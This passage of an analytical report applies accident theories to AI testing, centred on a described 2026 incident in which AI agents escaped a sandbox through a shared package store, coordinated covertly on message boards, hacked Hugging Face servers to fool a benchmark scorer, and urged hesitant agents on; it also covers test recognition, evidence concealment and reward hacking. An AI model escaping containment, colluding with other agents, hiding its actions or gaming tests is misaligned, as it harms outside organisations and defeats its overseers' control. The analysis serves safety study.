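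These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty checks affect at least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the problems might score only about 84 per cent. A model that remembered the expected answers could score higher. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI did not choose the 138 audited problems at random, so the audit cannot show how common faulty checks are in the other 362.

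The audit supports Downer's view that a test may rest on a false belief. It also shows that people can find such beliefs when they look, though auditing 138 programming problems is much easier than finding out how aluminium ages over 20 years in salty air.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if something in the task reveals that it is a test, whereas a sheet of aluminium cracks in the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. This makes the problem of relevance harder than in Downer's cases, because a difference between test and real use that would not matter to a machine can change the model's behaviour if the model detects it.

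METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but did not quantify how often this happened. Recognising a test does not by itself weaken the evidence, since a model could still act as it would anywhere else. If the model does change its behaviour, however, the evidence is much weaker.

Imagine a model that causes harm in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. If its developer runs 3,000 tests, only 150 of them provide any evidence about real use. The chance that the model passes every one is

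0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.86

If the model recognised no tests, the chance would be only 5 per cent. The developer could make up for the loss by running 60,000 tests instead of 3,000, but no number of tests would be enough if the model recognised every one.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing what it had done, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

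The danger in this reasoning is that if good and bad behaviour are both grounds for worry, no test result could reassure anybody. METR partly avoids this problem by saying what else would help. It argues that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, and that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Three million tasks

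Even with perfectly representative tests, rare harms take a lot of testing to rule out. If a model causes serious harm in one task in a million, the chance that three million tasks pass without any is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A developer therefore needs about three million representative tasks without serious harm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to the jetliner's billion hours, but AI developers can collect the evidence much faster. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day would reach three million in 43 minutes. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, so common failures are soon discovered.

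But the developer has to find out about any harm that occurs. If it hears of only one case in ten, it needs 30 million tasks instead of three million. If it collects the evidence from real use, the harm also happens to real people. At a true rate of one in 100,000, three million tasks would produce about 30 serious harms before the count was complete.

One in a million is also a modest target for a large service. At 100 million tasks a day, it allows 100 serious harms a day. Some harms would be unacceptable even once a year, which for this service means a rate below one in 36.5 billion tasks. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 110 billion tasks without such a harm, or about three years of service. A larger service would also need about three years, because it would have to show a lower rate of harm per task.

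### A new leader every seven weeks

AI developers show little of what Downer calls innovative restraint. Jetliner manufacturers, by contrast, have spent 70 years building versions of the same basic design. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found in 2026 that the leading AI model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change 22 times in three years and about 520 times in 70 years. The comparison exaggerates somewhat, since a firm that uses AI can keep its old model when another company takes the lead.

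The count of three million tasks restarts if the next model differs from the last in ways that matter, and nobody can list all those ways in advance. Even a small doubt can outweigh a long record. Suppose that the old model has never caused serious harm, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its successor has a new fault that causes harm once in 1,000 tasks. The average risk from that fault is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

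This is ten times the target of one in a million, however good the old model's record is. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that developers should treat past deployments as precedent rather than proof, and that each more capable generation needs its own evidence of safety.

Much can change between versions with similar names, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved the release on 28 September after internal tests (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported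 that the model sometimes turned to external tools even when this might be unsafe.

One improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was that it was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The article describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop and ask. GPT-6 Astra's record would have been a poor basis for predicting this behaviour in the new model.

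### What AI tests do well

OpenAI found these problems before release and dropped a planned launch because of them, which is strong evidence that internal tests can affect decisions. The case is weaker evidence about what happens when safety and sales conflict, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

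Developers also learn more when a model fails a test than when it passes. A model that deceives people in a test is capable of deception, even if the test is artificial. But if the model behaves well, the developer still has to show that the test resembled real use. Downer's argument therefore weakens claims that a model is safe much more than findings that it is unsafe.

AI tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs. At that rate, about 200 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. A developer can run the same tests on every new version and change one detail at a time, whereas Boeing had to put half a fuselage through 150,000 cycles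 of pressure for one of its tests.

This makes up for some of the designs' instability. In the example of the successor with a possible new fault, 3,000 representative tests without harm would reduce that fault's average risk from one in 100,000 to about one in two million. A developer can therefore sometimes recover much of its confidence without repeating all three million tasks. But this works only if the fault is common enough to appear in a few thousand tests and the model does not behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

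Developers can also make a test harsher than real use. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its closed-off research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. But a model still in training may become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox. To reduce this gap, OpenAI's guidelines recommend using snapshots of the models in training as attackers (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

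Inspecting the model itself could help with problems that its behaviour does not reveal. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI to analyse how its models work internally. OpenAI also reads the text that models write while they work through a task, which makes cheating easier to catch if the model writes down its plan. METR had access to this text when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

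Nobody could see inside the glued joints of the Aloha aircraft while it was flying, but an AI developer can read every number in its model at any time. It is hard to know what the numbers mean, though. An inspector has to assume that a certain pattern indicates deception, or that the model's written reasoning includes the considerations that led to its action. These assumptions can also be false, but inspection is still valuable if it fails for different reasons from the behavioural tests.

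### Learning from failures

AI developers already learn from use, much as aviation does. OpenAI describes an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that disproved a mathematical conjecture. When staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. It also wrote that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, which is close to Downer's starting point.

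Researchers can study such failures more thoroughly than investigators can study a plane crash. They have a record of the agent's actions and, unlike crash investigators, can rerun the same model from the same point many times, with one thing changed, to see how often the run ends badly.

Lessons from AI failures may not stay useful for as long as lessons from aircraft accidents. After the Comet accidents, engineers understood why square windows were dangerous, and the explanation applied to every later airliner. An AI developer may train an unwanted behaviour out of a model without finding out why it arose. A new test for that behaviour will then detect it in the next model, but may miss a different behaviour with the same cause.

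OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of incidents, according to Asianet Newsable. Before Three Mile Island, about 2,000 event reports a year were too many for the American nuclear regulator to handle. AI developers can use software to sort through these incidents, but it may overlook a kind of failure that nobody has described to it.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches at OpenAI before he resigned, objects to relying on trial and error. He argues that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the consequences become less tolerable as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports.

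According to Downer, airports and airlines are as safe as they are partly because they learned from periodic failures, so AI companies cannot simply copy their safety. But Robinson's objection also counts against Downer's account, since learning from accidents works only if the accidents are small enough to survive. Developers can learn from an escape attempt that a sandbox stops, with little harm done, but the first failure of the sandbox itself may do much more harm.

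### Do safety cases answer Downer?

Some industries require an explicit argument for safety as well as test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why their systems are safe enough. That proposal did not cover firms that build products on somebody else's model.

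On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company says it should require structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

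In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, 卜 describes how the process should work. The case must cover the model's training, the sandbox and the monitoring. Someone else then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Any of the senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.

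The dissent report and the vetoes should be good at catching careless mistakes. They are less likely to catch the kind Downer describes, because the dissenter probably learned from the same research and past models as the authors. A Boeing engineer writing a dissent about the 737's fuselage in the 1970s would probably have believed, like everyone else, that cracks grow slowly.

A list of risks also cannot show that it is complete. Mowshowitz supports the guidelines, but he worries about arguing for safety by enumerating dangers and doubts that even the full list would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. Anthropic's first safety case about a model working against its developer, for Claude Opus 4, examined nine representative pathways to catastrophe, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. If the argument about each pathway had an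 independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was wrong would still be

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09

This leaves out any pathway that nobody thought of.

Two other provisions fit Downer's theory better because they apply when the case may be wrong. Under the first, OpenAI should begin pausing all related runs as soon as it discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The second, the automatic pause, limits the damage that a mistaken case can do. According to Mint, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, monitoring software alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. An automatic pause could have stopped the run sooner if nobody had acknowledged the alarm.

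The guidelines also recommend measuring how often models recognise tests and setting limits at which work must stop. This addresses one known way tests can mislead. But the limits depend on accurate measurement, and a model might recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover training, not the use of models inside or outside the company. A safety case is defined for a given context, so an argument that training is safe would not show that the refund agent is safe for its customers and their neighbours. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public, which closes part of the gap.

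A case can also take longer to prepare than a model stays in the lead. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 took six months, ran to 60 pages and drew on information from hundreds of people. At the rate Epoch found, the leading model would change nearly four times in that period. Later cases should be quicker because developers can reuse parts of earlier ones, but they then have to decide which parts still apply.

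OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to complement its safety cases. In November it signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

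Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developer, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that the models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed one. Apollo could test the monitors with planted examples, but these might not resemble reasoning that nobody has seen yet.

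## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 under the three theories

In July 2026, during a set of hacking tests, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was not using its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests, so the monitors could not catch the misbehaviour. By then, OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks and made several decisions about them. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August.

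### From a stray file to an intrusion

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access. The agents still need to install ordinary software, so OpenAI ran an internal package store that fetched it from the internet. Many sandboxes shared this store, and agents could leave files in it as well as download them. The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent left there dates from 20 April.

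On 8 May, a training task required an agent to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file of protein data left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, others were finding such notes and adding their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the store.

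| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | agents reach the internet through the store | an internal team notices this and the message board, but the leaders of incident response do not learn how important it is |
| 27 June | a security tool raises an alarm, which staff trace to agents in a hacking test | on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | heavy use by agents crashes the store, and staff find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and blocks the routes it knows about |
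| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19–20 July | an alarm reveals attacks on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face |

The repairs kept agents off the internet for only a few hours of testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed agents' records from the period. The earliest run in its data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI says agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight.

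The agents then found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Using these and some previously unknown flaws in the company's software, they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

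OpenAI did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A day later OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. The alarm that finally exposed the agents came from their attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

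### Choices made before July

OpenAI had given many research runs the same login for the package store. This was convenient, but it also let agents leave notes for one another without breaking into anything.

The company had also turned off safeguards to see what its models could do at full strength. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WTOP's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), objects to calling the agents rogue because "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." He is right about that, but his claim that the system followed its instructions is harder to accept. Wijk and colleagues report that each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

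After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during the same test. But about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and one may be enough if it can share what it finds with other agents.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible, although the test's developers had not intended this. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with the other 700, an unsolved task was therefore

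(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up.

Training had made agents more likely to look for a way round such tasks. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The company had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both useful in ordinary work.

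Most of the agents' effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours of setting up the July message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

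### A confluence with six weeks' warning

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. This is very close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident, since none of the three factors alone would have led to the break-in.

The package store also illustrates his point about safeguards. OpenAI used it partly so that sandboxes would not have to contact the public internet directly. This removed many direct connections but linked a large number of supposedly separate sandboxes to one machine with internet access. The test message behind the false missile warnings of 1980 was a safeguard of the same kind.

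The agents also affected one another in ways that a test of a single agent would miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board during the attack joined in.

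"Rare" is the least convincing word in OpenAI's description. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever find a way out. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and with 20,000 of them the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The first to succeed in its search can then post its method for the others.

By July, the sequence was no longer unexpected. On 27 June, staff had identified agents using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The agents exploited a different flaw in July but went through the same store for the same purpose. In Perrow's terms, that makes the July break-in closer to a component failure accident. Babcock & Wilcox had similarly seen a warning sequence at Davis-Besse before the accident at Three Mile Island.

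Tight coupling fits only the last part of the incident. The break-in on 11 July came 46 days after the first internet access in late May. Staff could stop the tests at any time, and did pause several after the outage, whereas nobody can pause the heat in a reactor core. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, events moved in hours, but OpenAI was not watching.

OpenAI had weeks to act, while Hugging Face knew nothing about the earlier signals and faced a fast attack from a system it did not control. A single point on Perrow's chart cannot show that one organisation had the slack and another suffered the damage.

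### Too quick for drift?

The advice on 27 June could be one of Dekker's small, reasonable-looking steps. Staff had found suspicious network activity in a test where agents try to hack software, and such a test probably sets off alarms even when it is going well. But OpenAI has not explained why the staff thought the test could continue. The decision would be good evidence of drift if they had already dismissed dozens of similar alarms that turned out to be harmless, but it may just have been a misjudgement if this was the first.

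The response to the outage fits Dekker's theory better. OpenAI's incident responders found a serious compromise, fixed what they had found and let the tests resume. Their repairs made the tests seem safe again, although the agents still had the same reasons to escape. Dekker thinks a protective structure can contribute to a failure in this way.

Normalization of deviance is a less convincing explanation. The team that noticed the message board in May had evidence that the leaders of the July response lacked, and people cannot get used to a danger they have not heard about. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains this better.

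The division between security and the study of model behaviour may have made the incident worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. The usual response to a security issue is to look for holes to close, and OpenAI closed several on 5 and 6 July. Someone studying the agents' behaviour would have been more likely to ask why they were trying to get out and whether they would look for another hole.

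Two months is a short time for drift, which took about fifteen years at Alaska Airlines. Calendar time may be the wrong measure for AI, since thousands of agents can make more attempts in a week than an airline makes maintenance decisions in a decade. But Dekker describes drift as happening when people adjust to what they see, and OpenAI's staff did not work at the agents' speed.

Something like drift happened in training, where each reward for an unintended method made the next attempt more likely. The organisations Dekker describes also repeat what has worked. But in training, an algorithm reinforced these steps automatically, without any person judging them acceptable, so this is better described as reward hacking than as an organisation lowering its standards.

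There is also little evidence of production pressure. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness when it set the sandbox rules, but every company does that. It resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the store, which could mean it was in a hurry or was confident in the repairs. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch depended directly on its results. Researchers can be under pressure even when there is no launch date, but nobody has published documents showing that this influenced the decisions in June and July.

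OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", wording that Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In another account published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the signals "should have" done so and that weaknesses in escalating early warnings had contributed to the incident. The second version is closer to Turner's view that disasters are failures of foresight. The "could have" version is hard to defend because an alarm had led staff to the right test two weeks before the break-in.

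### The belief in a sealed sandbox

Downer would start with OpenAI's belief that its sandbox was isolated. OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" in its July statement and later said that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The belief had evidence behind it but was false, since the agents escaped through flaws in the package store that neither OpenAI nor the store's manufacturer, JFrog, had known about.

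The incident illustrates Downer's problem of relevance, because the evidence came from a different situation. OpenAI set its network rules for the threat as it understood it then, before it had a model that was both this persistent and this inclined to cooperate. A sandbox that holds one agent for an hour may not hold a thousand agents that work for days and share their discoveries.

OpenAI also relied on the sandbox when it turned off the safeguards in its products, because the agents were not supposed to be able to reach anything outside it. As in the Aloha case, a single false belief weakened several defences at once.

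But the belief became less reasonable as evidence against it accumulated. Suppose that in early May OpenAI was 95 per cent confident that the sandbox was sound. Suppose also that agents would find a way out of a sound sandbox in one month out of 100, and out of a weak one in 80 months out of 100. After an escape in May, the chance that the sandbox is sound falls to

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.19

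Someone who started out very confident in the sandbox should now think it is probably weak, and the June takeover of the store should reduce their confidence further. The early July repairs would justify some renewed confidence, but only about the routes staff had found. These percentages are invented, and someone who thought even good sandboxes often leak would learn less from one escape. Still, it is hard to choose plausible numbers that leave the original belief intact.

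OpenAI got evidence against its belief from its own systems within weeks, whereas at Fukushima such evidence emerged over decades. On 7 July, the leaders of the response could reasonably think they had fixed the problem because they did not know how important the message board was, but the company as a whole had enough information to doubt it. Downer's theory therefore explains the escape in May quite well but does little to excuse the company's false belief in July.

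The test scores also depended on the questionable assumption that a model with a correct answer had solved the task as intended. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can use a particular flaw, but OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that the given flaw is useless in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. If that applies evenly to the 898 tasks, between 269 and 359 of them are impossible to solve as intended. Yet models had answered all but 198 correctly at least once. If both figures are right, models received credit for roughly 70 to 160 tasks that they could only have solved in some other way. The scores may therefore partly reflect skill at getting round the test rather than at using the given flaws.

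### Did it happen again?

Perrow would not expect the accident to repeat. Downer would expect it to repeat until engineers correct the false belief, and Dekker would expect it to repeat once precautions weaken again. Checking whether and when similar accidents happen is therefore a useful way to compare the theories, provided the later events resemble the first.

Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes reached the internet through the same store in May and again in July. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki for software developers. The researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes events that closely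 resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed them.

Two outside testers reported similar incidents, in which OpenAI's models reached the public internet during hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test set-ups and the models' growing abilities, and said these cases were separate from the Hugging Face incident. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, identifies the testers as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular.

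After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found that its own models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during tests, Axios reported. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), three models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April.

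This pattern counts against calling the Hugging Face break-in a normal accident in Perrow's strict sense. It fits Downer's theory better, because the people running these tests all seem to have trusted the environment to contain the agents. But a misconfigured test is an ordinary mistake that a careful check might have caught. And once a company has seen its agents escape, another escape for the same reason is a failure to learn, and Downer does not count such failures as rational accidents.

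The cases may also be less independent than they look. If developers use the same outside tester, one faulty set-up can produce incidents with several companies' models, and counting each incident as a separate confirmation would exaggerate the evidence. A shared contractor cannot explain every case, though, because the incidents involving OpenAI's own package store and a German wiki did not share a set-up with an outside laboratory. In all these cases, agents kept looking for another way to finish a task.

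People outside the companies also don't know how many tests passed without an escape. A few escapes in a hundred tests would be alarming, but the same number in a million would suggest that escapes are much rarer. Developers are more likely to search their old records after a famous accident, so a cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 does not prove that escapes became more common.

Despite the training pauses that followed, an agent in training got past the internet restrictions again in September. Monitoring software flagged that escape within minutes, whereas the alarm that exposed the July escape came eleven days after it. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing escapes but had not learned how to prevent them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expected that better security controls alone would not stop similar incidents as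 agents improve.

### Six days on site

The investigators whose findings appear above were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. This access put them in a good position to establish what the agents did during the attack.

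The investigators could say much less about why OpenAI failed to prevent the incident. OpenAI had set the inquiry period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover the events in training since May, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

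The three theories differ most on those subjects. A record of an agent's reasoning on 11 July can show how agents influenced one another, which bears on Perrow's theory, but not what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June or how confident OpenAI's engineers had been in the sandbox. On these two questions, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account, which METR and Redwood did not check. This is one reason METR has called for independent investigations of root causes.

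The extra visits made a difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked for a broader set and substantially revised their report after receiving it. Records selected for signs of an attack help investigators reconstruct it, but they give a distorted picture of what agents usually did.

The three investigators could not read all of the larger set, because a single record was often millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and it made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no case in which it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

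The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the cases they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they also say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

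## Remedies the theories recommend, and where they conflict

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the holes it had found in its package store, but by 8 July its agents had internet access again. A better remedy depends on how one explains the failure. Perrow would have examined how the sandboxes were linked, Dekker what happened to the warning in May, and Downer how much anybody should have trusted the sandbox.

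### Less to break

Perrow blamed the structure of the system, so he wanted to change it by removing connections, adding slack and limiting the damage any one system can do. OpenAI could have given each sandbox its own copy of the software it needed. This would have been less convenient, but it would have prevented agents from leaving notes for one another, even if nobody had foreseen a message board.

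The company with the refund agent limited each refund to £200 but set no limit on the total. If the agent had needed approval after paying out £20,000, it would have stopped after about 105 refunds instead of 40,000. But if a faulty meter really had overcharged 5,000 customers, the same limit would have delayed their refunds. Stock markets have safeguards with a similar drawback. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "circuit breakers" that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

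As a last resort, Perrow recommended abandoning technologies whose worst accidents would be intolerable, including nuclear power. With AI, this advice is easier to apply to a single use than to the whole technology. A government could forbid AI systems to launch weapons and still let the same models translate documents. But banning a use does not prevent harm that occurs before a system is put to use, as when OpenAI's prototype caused damage during a test.

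### People who expect surprises

The high reliability school has more faith in organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied its findings to AI. He lists five habits of organisations that run dangerous technology well:

- They study every known failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
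- They employ people with different kinds of training, so that somebody can offer a second explanation of an odd event.
- They always have a small group who know the current state of the whole operation.
- They practise improvising.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and they spread news of anomalies widely instead of sending it up a fixed path.

The last habit might have helped OpenAI in May, when the people who needed to know about the message board did not hear about it. It would be harder to follow now that the company is examining thousands of incidents, because people who receive every report will soon stop reading them.

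Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. His example is the South Wales police's face recognition system, which found an average of about 16 people wanted on warrants and raised 163 false alarms per event across 15 public events. He thinks a police force could manage this if people carefully checked every alarm, but an officer with a body camera, facing somebody who may be armed, could not. He would therefore rule out a use when the people involved could not handle its errors, whereas Perrow would ban one because of the damage it could do.

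He also suggests that AI systems should watch the human team for complacency, overconfidence and hubris, and have the power to halt operations. This is less convincing, because somebody would have to test whether the software could recognise hubris, and a program that can halt operations adds another way for them to go wrong.

There is little evidence that these habits can be transferred. Dietterich cites a report that the US Navy adopted them on ships like the Vincennes after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but this shows only that the Navy thought them worth adopting.

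### Standards that stay put

Dekker and Vaughan described people who followed the rules and still drifted, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. Barkett and colleagues recommend changing who has the power to stop a release. Safety staff should report to people who are not responsible for release dates, and managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule them. Anyone who objects on safety grounds should get a written answer. Releases should go out in stages, each requiring evidence that the previous one was safe.

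They also recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and write down the decisions that could have led to the failure. In August, this might have led somebody at the refund company to consider the higher limit, the reduced monitoring and the customer ratings together for the first time, though not necessarily to think of the neighbours.

Comparing current practice with the original standard takes little effort. The refund company could have kept a one-page record that its system started with refunds of up to £50, a check of every conversation and a month-long trial. The original standard can also be wrong, as with the £50 limit, which had staff approving almost everything. The record is still useful because people then have to justify the total change from the original standard, not just the latest step.

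Protecting dissent is harder. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who believe Balesni may keep quiet even if he is wrong.

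A 2026 Illinois law addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly and give directors a quarterly summary (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox who foresaw the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island had no such right. A monthly reply requirement would have made it harder for a manager to respond with only a remark by the water cooler.

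### Slow change and modest claims

Downer's lessons from aviation are to keep designs similar, study every failure, and claim no more reliability than tests can show. AI developers will not wait decades between designs, but they can change one thing at a time and keep the old version for the most important work.

They can also describe their evidence more exactly. OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated". If it had instead reported how many runs, and of what length, had passed without an agent escaping, anyone planning a longer test with more agents would have seen that the record did not cover it.

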